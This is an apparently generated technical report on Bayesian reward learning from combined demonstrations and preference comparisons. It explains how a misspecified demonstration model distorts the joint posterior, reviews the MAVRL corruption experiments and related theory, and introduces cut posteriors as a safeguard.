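# Keeping a misspecified feedback source from corrupting a learned reward

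## How demonstrations and preferences are combined into one belief about a reward

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers a reward function from human feedback instead of using one that an engineer wrote. A reward function scores states or behaviours by how much a person wants them. Writing one by hand is difficult because it is easy to leave out something the person cares about. For example, if a household robot's reward counts only the time it takes to cross a room, the robot will go straight over a clean rug.

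Most evidence about a reward comes in two forms. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, such as a driver steering a car through a merge. A preference comparison is a person's choice of the better of two behaviours, such as two filmed merges. Each form is a feedback channel, a kind of evidence with its own statistical model of how people produce it. Many methods now combine both channels into a single probability distribution over reward functions. This makes good use of scarce human time, but a wrong model of one channel then distorts the shared estimate. Statisticians in other fields have handled this problem by cutting the suspect part of a model off from the quantities that a trusted part can estimate alone. In reward learning, the connections that such a cut would remove depend on how the channels are combined.

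Bayes' theorem combines demonstrations and preferences into one belief about the reward. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the reward function, which in the simplest case are a short list of weights, such as one for staying off the rug and one for reaching the goal. A prior, p(θ), spreads probability over the possible values of θ before any feedback arrives. A likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability that a person whose wants match θ would produce the observed feedback. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product so that it sums to one gives the posterior, p(θ | data), which researchers in this field often call a belief. A distribution suits the problem better than a single best guess because many rewards explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which brought this approach to demonstrations, gives an example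 of a process with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the expert's actions.

### The two likelihoods

Take demonstrations first. In state s the person chooses an action a. Let Q_θ(s, a) be the total reward the person can expect after taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Ramachandran and Amir make an action exponentially more probable the higher its value:

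p(a | s, θ) = exp(β_D Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β_D Q_θ(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β_D (beta, for demonstrations) measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. When it is zero, the person acts at random. If two actions differ in value by one unit, the person takes the better one 73% of the time when β_D is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 5. Such a person is called "Boltzmann-rational" because the formula is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. If we also assume that the person's way of acting stays the same over time, the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product of these terms over all its steps.

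The model allows for only one kind of error. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its randomness as optimisation error, meaning that the person tries to choose the best action but sometimes fails, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A driver who habitually leaves too small a gap is making a different kind of error, which the formula cannot describe at any value of β_D.

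For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with total rewards R_θ(ξ₁) and R_θ(ξ₂). Then

p(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | θ) = exp(β_P R_θ(ξ₁)) / [exp(β_P R_θ(ξ₁)) + exp(β_P R_θ(ξ₂))]

where β_P is the rationality coefficient for preferences. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The rewards are almost equal, the model puts the answer near fifty-fifty, and the reply is nearly worthless as evidence.

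In both formulas, the reward and the coefficient β appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the results unchanged. With one channel, the scale of β is therefore just a choice of units. But when two channels share the same θ, the ratio of β_D to β_P represents how much more reliable the person is as a demonstrator than as a judge, and rescaling the reward cannot correct an error in that ratio.

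### One form for many kinds of feedback

The resemblance between the formulas is no accident. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as the same choice made from different menus. Their framework needs the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour whose reward one can compute. An option's probability is then proportional to exp(β × the reward of that behaviour). In a comparison the menu is the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration it is every trajectory the person could have performed. (The version above, with Q and single actions, is a variant that they mention.)

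The framework also covers feedback that does not look like a choice, such as switching a robot off. The person can either press the off button or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot halts and stays put, and leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to finish, so a button press becomes a comparison between two trajectories. The framework handles corrections by hand and spoken instructions in the same way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

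Jeon and colleagues add that an implicit menu of options is risky because nobody observes it and the designer may get it wrong. Someone teleoperating a robot arm with seven joints cannot produce every trajectory the arm could follow, so a clumsy path may have been the best one they could produce. Comparisons avoid this problem because both options are visible.

### The joint posterior and its two assumptions

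Let P stand for the preference data. Bayes' theorem for both data sets together reads, with ∝ for "proportional to",

p(θ | D, P) ∝ p(θ) · p(D, P | θ)

The rules of probability always allow the last factor to split as p(D | θ) · p(P | D, θ). Now suppose that, for anyone who already knows θ, seeing the demonstrations is no help in predicting the comparisons. Then p(P | D, θ) is simply p(P | θ), and

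p(θ | D, P) ∝ p(θ) · p(D | θ) · p(P | θ)

The joint posterior is the prior times one likelihood per feedback channel, each at full strength. DemPref, the algorithm of Bıyık and colleagues, starts from the demonstrations and then multiplies in the likelihood of each preference answer in turn, but the same data in reverse order would give the same belief. Order affects only which questions the robot picks. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot choosing its questions for information gain learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations first as by collecting them last.

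Multiplying the channels' likelihoods assumes that the channels are independent given the reward, which can fail. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines a driver's physical correction with what the driver says at that moment. The meaning of "Stay away!" depends on whether the driver is steering away from a traffic cone or a puddle, so *QuickLAP* uses the longer form, in which the likelihood of the words depends on the correction as well as on θ. Independence is easier to defend for demonstrations and comparisons gathered in separate sessions, though one person's misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

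The product also relies on each likelihood being correct, which is more doubtful. Bıyık and colleagues cite driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations. DemPref's starting belief also omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, the sum over alternative trajectories. This is exact only if that sum is the same for every θ. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

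### Why anyone combines them

Combining demonstrations and comparisons is useful because they leave different gaps. A demonstration covers a long sequence of decisions, but only along the path the person took. A comparison can test a trade-off anywhere, including in situations that a competent driver never gets into, but each two-way answer gives at most one bit of information. Larian and colleagues examined how large a set of rewards stays consistent with each type of feedback. They found that demonstrations left the smallest set with a budget of five queries, while comparisons did so with unlimited feedback.

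Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited data can determine about a reward. Infinitely many demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person still leave the reward open in two ways: bonuses for entering states can be offset by penalties for leaving them, and reward can be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. Infinitely many Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between arbitrary pieces of trajectory determine the reward on every transition that can occur, so adding demonstrations can only reduce the amount of data needed. As Skalse and colleagues stress, the result for comparisons depends heavily on the assumed noise, because the frequency of mistaken answers reveals how far apart two trajectories are in reward. The result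 still matters for the rest of this report, because cutting off a misspecified source is only worth considering if the trusted source can identify the reward alone.

### MAVRL, a current method

Earlier systems often avoided the joint posterior. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train a separate reward model for each of six feedback types and combine them in an ensemble. Others start with demonstrations and use preferences afterwards, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that this can lose information found only in the demonstrations. Joint training has since spread to language models. A method in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) learns one reward by maximising the likelihood of demonstration and preference data together.

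*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) makes the Bayesian product practical for neural networks. It handles preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. A single network, the reward encoder, takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward. During training, the method samples rewards from the encoder and uses each channel's own likelihood to compute how probable that channel's data are under them. The exact posterior would require integrating over all reward functions, so the method uses variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the one that maximises the expected log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The method adds the channels' log-likelihoods without weighting one channel against another.

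The demonstration likelihood, however, needs Q-values, which come from a second network. An extra term in the objective keeps that network consistent with the encoder's rewards, and demonstrations affect the reward only through this term. Its coefficient, which Baur and colleagues tune by automatic search, is therefore in effect a weight on the demonstrations.

The experiments simulate feedback using the same likelihoods the learner assumes, so the learner's feedback models are correct. The table shows returns averaged over ten runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

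| Environment | Preferences only | Demonstrations only | Both | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Combining all four feedback types works well nearly everywhere, and far better than averaging separately trained reward models, which scored only 54.9 on the cliff grid. Combining just preferences and demonstrations helps less. The pair beats the better of the two alone only in CartPole, and in LunarLander it does much worse than demonstrations alone. Using both does protect against having picked the weaker type, and it gives a learned reward closer to the true one on two of the three grids. Part of the advantage of using all four types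 comes from having more feedback samples. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of samples fixed, the full combination scored 46.3 on the trap grid, against 74.5 for preferences alone, although it remained among the best performers in the three control tasks.

### What sets the weight of a channel

A method weights its channels even if nobody sets the weights by hand. Taking logarithms turns the joint posterior into a sum with one term for every comparison and one for every demonstrated step. The more sharply a term curves around its peak, the more strongly it holds the joint estimate near that peak. For a two-way choice with a single reward weight θ, that curvature is β²d²q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the choice and d is how fast the gap between the two options grows with θ. When choices are close, q is near one half, and a channel with n observations has a total weight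 of roughly nβ²d²/4. The joint estimate is then approximately the average of the channels' separate estimates, weighted by these totals.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on β. Baur and colleagues use 64 comparisons with β_P = 5 and one demonstration with β_D = 10 in their grid worlds. Suppose the demonstration has ten steps, all choices are close and d is the same throughout. The comparisons then weigh 64 × 25 = 1,600 and the demonstration 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 38% of the total. Had the designer assumed β_D = 5 instead, the same demonstration would count for 14%. (For lopsided choices q(1 − q) shrinks as β grows, so the effect of β is less simple there.)

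In Abi Nader and colleagues' method, the weights appear explicitly in the update formula. The method assigns a variance to the driver's words, based on a language model's confidence in its interpretation of them. The words determine the new estimate as that variance goes to zero, and the physical correction dominates as it grows. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting for two batches of demonstrations, which get different rationality values but share one reward. The usual practice of pooling the batches would treat every demonstration as equally informative.

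The amount of data should matter just as directly, since ten times as many comparisons contribute ten times as many terms. But MAVRL's objective, as printed, averages the terms within each channel, while the exact posterior sums them. With averaging, the balance between channels would depend mostly on the assumed noise.

According to a plain-language summary of *MAVRL*, the model determines on its own how much each feedback type should count. This weighting depends on β_D and β_P, which in the experiments above were set to the values that had generated the feedback. For real demonstrators, β_D is unknown, though one can try to estimate it from data. Baur and colleagues also tested their method with a badly wrong value of β_D.

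## What a wrong demonstration model does to the joint posterior

An example small enough to work out by hand shows the effect of a wrong model. A person wants a robot to take the clean path around a rug rather than the short path across it. There are two candidate rewards. If θ = +1, the clean path is worth one unit more than the short path, and if θ = −1, it is worth one unit less. The true value is +1, and the prior gives each candidate a probability of one half.

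The person gives ten demonstrations with an awkward joystick that pulls the robot toward the short path, so eight of them cross the rug. The person then compares the two paths five times and picks the clean one every time. The designer doesn't know the joystick is faulty and assumes a rationality coefficient of 2 for both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

With β = 2 and a gap of one unit, the formula gives the better path a probability of 88% and the worse path 12%. A choice of the clean path is therefore about 7.4 times as probable under θ = +1 as under θ = −1, and a choice of the short path is equally strong evidence for θ = −1. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so each clean choice adds 2 to the log odds in favour of the truth and each short choice subtracts 2.

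| Evidence | Clean path | Short path | Log odds for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5 | 0 | +10 |
| Demonstrations | 2 | 8 | −12 |
| Both together | 7 | 8 | −2 |

The comparisons alone would give the true reward a probability of 99.995%, and a cut would return the same answer. Adding the ten demonstrations lowers that probability to 12% (log odds of −2), leaving 88% on the wrong reward.

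Suppose the designer notices the disagreement and asks for ten more demonstrations to settle it. The new demonstrations come from the same joystick and fail at the same rate. Together, the old and new demonstrations contribute −24, the total falls from −2 to −14, and the probability of the truth drops below one in a million.

The arithmetic is correct. If θ were −1, a person would give five clean answers in a row only about once in 40,000 times, which should look suspicious. But the only alternative in the model is θ = +1, under which eight or more bad demonstrations out of ten would occur about once in 700,000 times. The real explanation is a bad joystick, and Bayes' theorem cannot give it any probability because the designer left it out of the model.

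### Why more data makes it worse

Statisticians measure how far a model is from the process behind the data with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is the distribution that really produces the data and p_θ is the model's distribution at parameter value θ, then

KL(q ‖ p_θ) = Σ_x q(x) log [q(x) / p_θ(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

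Apart from the prior, the log odds between two parameter values after n independent observations are the sum of n log-likelihood ratios, one per observation. By the law of large numbers, this sum is close to n times the expected value of one ratio, which is the difference between the two values' divergences from the data distribution. The log odds in favour of the value with the smaller divergence therefore grow in proportion to n. If the model is correct, that is the true value, whose divergence is zero, but if the model is wrong, another value may have a smaller divergence than the true one, and the log odds in its favour also grow in proportion to n.

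The joystick demonstrator takes the clean path 20% of the time. The divergence between this behaviour and the demonstration model's prediction is 1.23 under the true reward, θ = +1, but only 0.03 under the wrong one, θ = −1. Each further demonstration therefore lowers the log odds of the true reward by 1.2 on average. Because the wrong reward fits the demonstrations almost perfectly, a designer who checked only that fit would see no sign of trouble.

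Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). They showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior gathers around the points of smallest divergence among those the prior allows. The usual requirement is that the prior put some probability near the closest point, but Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) where this is not enough. A review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a mixture of several parameter values instead of the single closest one. These complications don't arise with two candidate rewards and independent choices, as in the joystick example.

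The posterior also narrows as it settles. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a misspecified posterior is approximately normal in large samples and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, but its width need not match the real sampling error of that estimate. An interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time can therefore do so at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that such intervals can be too narrow or too wide. This is a secondary worry for a reward learner, because even an interval of the right width would be centred on the closest parameter value instead of the true one, and with enough data it would exclude the truth.

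With two channels, the same argument applies to the sum of the log-likelihoods. After n_P comparisons and n_D demonstrations, the joint posterior concentrates where

n_P · KL_P(θ) + n_D · KL_D(θ)

is smallest, with KL_P and KL_D standing for the divergences in the two channels. If the preference model is right, the first term is zero at the truth. The second term is smallest somewhere else. The outcome therefore depends on the mix of data. Someone who answers comparisons exactly as the model assumes adds about 1.5 to the log odds of the truth per answer, while each joystick demonstration subtracts 1.2. With more than about eight comparisons for every ten demonstrations, the joint posterior converges on the right reward, and with fewer it converges on the wrong one.

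That all-or-nothing outcome comes from allowing only two values of θ. If θ can be any number and the two channels supply equal amounts of data, the joint posterior concentrates near 0.08, although the true value is 1. The robot would end up almost indifferent between the paths, even though neither the comparisons nor the demonstrations are evidence of indifference. The posterior's standard deviation would be about 0.22 with ten observations per channel and 0.02 with a thousand. In the latter case, the true value would lie some forty standard deviations from the estimate.

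### How demonstration models fail

A demonstration likelihood can be wrong in two broad ways. It may have the right form and a wrong fixed value, typically of β_D, so that the learner misjudges how noisy the person is. Or no value of its parameters may reproduce what the person does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models are misspecified in most applications. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for inferring a reward from demonstrations.)

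The second kind of failure is systematic bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) lists several biases that behavioural economists have documented, including short-sightedness, optimism and the uneven treatment of gains and losses. The driver who habitually leaves too small a gap is another example.

A learner can infer the wrong reward when it mistakes short-sightedness for a preference. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) describes a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks toward it. A Boltzmann-rational person would go that way only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two are comparable. Chan and colleagues also tested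 several kinds of irrationality on randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car. Assuming Boltzmann rationality (with β = 10) harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the learner knew which bias the person had, some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

People also act on false beliefs about the environment. Someone who misjudges how a robot arm responds will choose actions that would make sense if the arm worked as they imagined. Hong and colleagues mention operators unfamiliar with a control interface, whose behaviour leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. The joystick is another example if the person misunderstands it. If the person understands it but cannot hold it straight, the learner is instead wrong about the person's options, because it assumes that they could have produced a clean path and chose not to. Freedman, Shah and Dragan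 studied this error and found that it is catastrophic in some cases, according to Skalse and Abate's summary in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The learner may also have the wrong model of the environment, and then it misreads even a flawless demonstration.

Missing features are harder to assign to one channel. Suppose the person steers around a corner because a sharper turn strains the wrist. If the model omits wrist strain, the learner will attribute the detour to something in the room. Wrist strain matters only while demonstrating, so the omission makes only the demonstration likelihood wrong. But if the person cares about noise and the reward function has no term for it, both likelihoods are wrong because they share that reward function, and trusting the demonstrations less does not help.

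In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that real behaviour shows all the known kinds of suboptimality at once, plus others that nobody has modelled yet. They add that people often make gestures meant to communicate a goal rather than achieve it. A model that accounts for only one bias will therefore usually remain misspecified.

### How large the error can get

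Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that demonstrations alone generally cannot reveal which model of the person is right, because any observed behaviour is compatible with many pairs of a reward and a way of acting on it. For example, a person who always takes the best action for some reward behaves exactly like a person who always takes the worst action for the negative of that reward. Schwarzer and colleagues explain that preferring simple explanations is not enough to recover what the person really wants. The learner needs assumptions about behaviour, or evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known.

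Some assumption about the person's behaviour is unavoidable, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The person's behaviour comes from the true reward R* through the real function g. The learner assumes a different function, f, and looks for a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). The question is how far R_h can be from R*.

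For their first results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) counted a learned reward as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is highly sensitive to errors. The Boltzmann model does better, recovering the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, which the joystick demonstrator does not do.

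When demonstrations are the only data, a wrong β alone does no harm by these standards, because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. This no longer holds in a joint posterior, where the comparisons fix the reward's scale.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor (the number that sets how much less later rewards count) or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. Designers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily and can rarely find out afterwards which value a person's behaviour reflected. These results all assume unlimited data, so collecting more demonstrations would not solve either problem.

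An all-or-nothing standard cannot tell a small error from a large one. In their 2024 paper Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between rewards. Ordinary distance between the reward values is no use for this. Doubling every reward moves it a long way without changing the ranking of any policy, while a very small reward and its negative are close together and rank all policies in opposite orders. So they first remove the parts of a reward that make no difference to the ranking, then scale what is left to a fixed length, and take half the distance between the results. This gives a number from 0 to 1 that is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. They call the assumed model ε-robust to a given error if the learned reward is always within a distance ε of the true one. (The formal definition adds some conditions that exclude odd cases, for example that the learner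 never sees behaviour its model says is impossible.)

They conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the learned reward. A small example makes this plausible. A person with β = 1 who values one action 0.02 above another picks it 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit lowers that to 49.5%, the learned reward ranks the two actions the wrong way round. Such a small change in behaviour can reverse the ranking because the person is nearly indifferent between the actions.

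Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they first prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the learned reward. They consider continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and a learner that picks the single best-fitting reward. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones. For any dataset and any divergence above zero, they construct a demonstrator who stays within that divergence in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half the maximum possible. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unusual data.

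This construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so a nearly identical steering angle could have a completely different probability. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. Their intuition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the divergence, averaged over the states the person visits, so halving the error in the human model halves the bound. They tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and one derived from real players, and found that small errors in the model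 led to small errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation problem where it fails. Skalse and Abate also object to using ordinary distance between parameters, for the reason given above. The two sets of results are compatible, since one describes the worst case and the other the average case under a smoothness assumption. Neither is very reassuring about the joystick. A model that predicted a coin flip for every demonstration would have a divergence of 0.19 from that demonstrator's behaviour, while the assumed model at the true reward has a divergence of 1.23. The guarantee that small errors stay small does not apply to an error of that size. The bound of Hong and colleagues also has no term for the number of demonstrations,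 so collecting more of them does not tighten it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates, such as mazes with different walls, and tries to learn a reward that works in all of them. For an expert who acts on a slightly wrong reward, the paper bounds the loss from using the learned reward by the sum of two terms. The first comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. It is how much worse the expert does than the best possible policy, judged by the true reward, in the available environment where this gap is largest.

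The theorem covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and one whose choices are more random or less random than the learner assumes. In the second case, the shortfall grows no faster than the square of the relative error in β. But the theorem assumes that one reward, close to the true one, explains the expert's behavior in every environment. A faulty joystick may not meet that condition. If it always pulls to the left, the person using it will seem to like the rug in rooms where the rug is on the left and to avoid it in rooms where the rug is on the right, and no single reward fits both. The theorem also covers only demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues' experiments don't test the bias term because their simulated expert follows the true reward.

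### What happened when researchers corrupted MAVRL's feedback

All of this theory concerns demonstrations alone. The closest thing to a test of a whole joint posterior is a set of experiments in which Baur and colleagues deliberately corrupted the feedback given to MAVRL.

The experiments changed how the feedback was generated but left the learner's assumptions as they were. The corrupted demonstrations came from a simulated person with a coefficient β_D of 0.1, while the learner assumed 10. If two actions differ in value by one unit, this person picks the better one 52% of the time, but the learner assumes 99.995%. For preferences, the true coefficient was 0.01 and the assumed one was 5. For ratings, random noise with a standard deviation of 2 was added to each clip's value before the simulated person scored it, and the learner assumed no such noise. For stop signals, the simulated person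 was far more reluctant to press the button than the learner assumed (a sensitivity setting of 0.1 against 2).

They applied each corruption separately and then all four at once, in three grid worlds with ten random seeds each. The table gives the performance of the full four-channel combination on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, with the standard error after each ±.

| Corrupted channel | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
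|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Preferences | 90.3 ± 8.7 | 90.0 ± 10.0 | 91.9 ± 5.8 |
| Ratings | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Stop signals | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 90.0 ± 10.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 ± 13.3 | 50.0 ± 16.7 | 73.0 ± 9.0 |
| All four | 43.2 ± 13.2 | 50.0 ± 16.7 | 53.8 ± 4.4 |

The joint learner keeps at least 90% of its original performance when its preferences, ratings or stop signals are corrupted. The same corruptions do much more harm to a learner that has only the corrupted channel. On the sparse grid, a learner with only preferences falls from 80.0 to 20.0, and one with only stop signals falls from 90.0 to 20.0. Baur and colleagues conclude that joint inference limits the effect of a fault in one channel instead of spreading it.

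Demonstrations are the exception, and the paper calls them the "structural weak point". On the cliff and sparse grids, corrupting the demonstrations alone does about as much damage as corrupting every feedback source. The damage is milder on the trap grid, perhaps because demonstrations contribute little there even when they are good. Used alone on that grid, they score 46.5 when clean and 43.0 when corrupted.

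In these grids the learner receives 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. On the cliff grid, one bad demonstration among these 385 pieces of feedback cuts performance by more than half. Averaging within each channel probably explains part of this drop, because it gives the demonstration as much weight as all 64 comparisons together. With an assumed β_D of 10, the learner then treats every aimless step as a nearly flawless decision. There are also no other demonstrations to offset the bad one, whereas random answers to 64 comparisons contradict one another and partly cancel out.

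Part of the fall from 100 must come from losing a good demonstration, and would occur even if the learner ignored the bad one. Comparing the result with MAVRL's performance on clean feedback and no demonstrations can separate this loss from the harm the bad demonstration does.

| Clean feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and ratings | 91.9 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
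| Preferences and stop signals | 77.0 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| Ratings and stop signals | 72.1 | 70.6 | 64.1 |

Every pair does better than all four channels with a corrupted demonstration on the cliff and sparse grids, as do two of the three pairs on the trap grid. Preferences alone also do better on all three grids, with scores of 59.2, 80.0 and 78.3. So it seems the learner would have done better without the demonstration, even if it also lost a clean channel.

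The comparison is rough because the natural benchmark would be preferences, ratings and stop signals together, and Baur and colleagues report no combination of three channels. The amount of feedback is also uncertain. According to one appendix, the corruption tests used models tuned under an equal total budget for every combination, but according to the main text, they used the fixed allocation above. The clean scores in the corruption tests exactly match those from the fixed allocation, and the clean scores of the pairs come from that allocation too, so both sides of the comparison probably used the same allocation.

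The standard errors are also large. On the sparse grid, five complete successes and five complete failures would give 50.0 ± 16.7, and two more successes would have closed the gap to the weakest pair. The evidence is firmer on the cliff grid, where two standard errors above 38.1 is 64.7. This is below the weakest pair's 72.1 but above the 59.2 from preferences alone.

The tests are also limited because Baur and colleagues corrupted the noise level without introducing a directional bias. A nearly random demonstrator has no consistent leaning, so a single demonstration is misleading only because it happens to wander one way. With many such demonstrations, the wandering would largely average out and the learner would tend toward a flat reward. The joystick errs in the same direction every time, so the distortion it causes gets worse with more data. The tests therefore show how badly an overtrusted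 demonstration can distort a joint estimate, but not the steady convergence on a wrong reward that the theory predicts. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its systematic biases, to future work. They also did not test a cut, so it is unknown whether one would have restored the lost performance.

### Noise across six types of feedback

An earlier study by Metz and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, seems at first to point the other way. They added increasing amounts of noise to six types of simulated feedback, mostly for robots learning to walk or run. They scaled the noise to the spread of the underlying quantities so that it would be comparable across types. For ratings, they added random errors in proportion to the ten-point scale. For comparisons, they had the simulated person compare slightly wrong rewards, which mostly flipped answers when the rewards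 were close. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded states and actions by a fraction of their usual variation.

They then measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one. For ratings and comparisons, the correlation started high but dropped considerably as the noise grew. For demonstrations, it started lower but changed less. Descriptions, in which the person scores a whole cluster of similar situations, held up best.

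However, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a reward's correlation with the true reward and the performance of an agent trained on it. In a simulated humanoid, agents trained on rewards that correlated poorly with the true one came close to expert performance, particularly when the rewards were learned from demonstrations. Moderate noise sometimes improved final performance, most clearly for corrections, where the person improves on an attempt by the robot. Metz and colleagues suspect the noise stops the learner from drawing overly strong conclusions from pairs that are almost equal.

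The main reason for the difference from MAVRL is probably the demonstration model. Metz and colleagues turn each demonstration into a comparison, assuming only that it is better than a stretch of random behaviour, instead of using the Boltzmann formula with Q-values. A slightly noisy expert demonstration is still better than random behaviour, so the comparison stays correct when the noise increases. The Boltzmann likelihood with β_D = 10 requires the much stronger assumption that almost every step was the best one available, and a few bad steps are enough to make that false. The corruption was also milder, since Metz and colleagues added noise to expert demonstrations, while Baur and colleagues replaced the expert with someone acting nearly at random. Metz and colleagues also train a separate reward model for each type of feedback, so a bad demonstration cannot change what the learner infers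 from comparison feedback and can only affect the final average.

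## The cut posterior when the shared parameter is a reward

Metz and colleagues' separate reward models protect the comparisons from a bad demonstration, but they leave the designer with several rewards to average. Cutting feedback gives the same protection with a single reward. The learner infers the reward from the comparisons alone, then holds that reward fixed while using the demonstrations to learn about the demonstrator.

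Some of the first applications of the cut posterior were in pharmacology, as Yu, Nott and Smith (2021) describe in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models*. Researchers trusted their model of how a drug's concentration in the blood changes over time, but were less sure of their model of what that concentration does to the body. A joint analysis can shift the estimated concentrations to make the doubtful model fit better, and a cut prevents this.

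### Two modules that share a reward

In 2015 Martyn Plummer defined the cut posterior for a model with two modules, and most later work starts from that definition. A module is a part of a statistical model, here one channel's likelihood and its priors. Module 1 holds the trusted data and depends only on the shared parameters. Module 2 holds the suspect data and also depends on parameters of its own.

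In reward learning, the shared parameters are the reward parameters θ. Module 1 consists of the prior p(θ) and the preference likelihood p(P | θ). Module 2 consists of the demonstration likelihood p(D | θ, λ) and a prior p(λ | θ), where λ stands for quantities that affect only the demonstrations, such as the demonstrator's rationality coefficient β_D or a steady pull in the joystick.

The joint posterior over both sets of parameters factors as

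p(θ, λ | P, D) = p(θ | P, D) · p(λ | θ, D)

The comparisons P do not appear in the second factor because they are no help in learning λ to anyone who already knows θ. The cut posterior keeps the second factor and replaces the first with the posterior from the comparisons alone:

p_cut(θ, λ | P, D) = p(θ | P) · p(λ | θ, D)

The difference between the two is a single term. By Bayes' theorem,

p(θ | P, D) ∝ p(θ | P) · p(D | θ), with p(D | θ) = ∫ p(D | θ, λ) p(λ | θ) dλ

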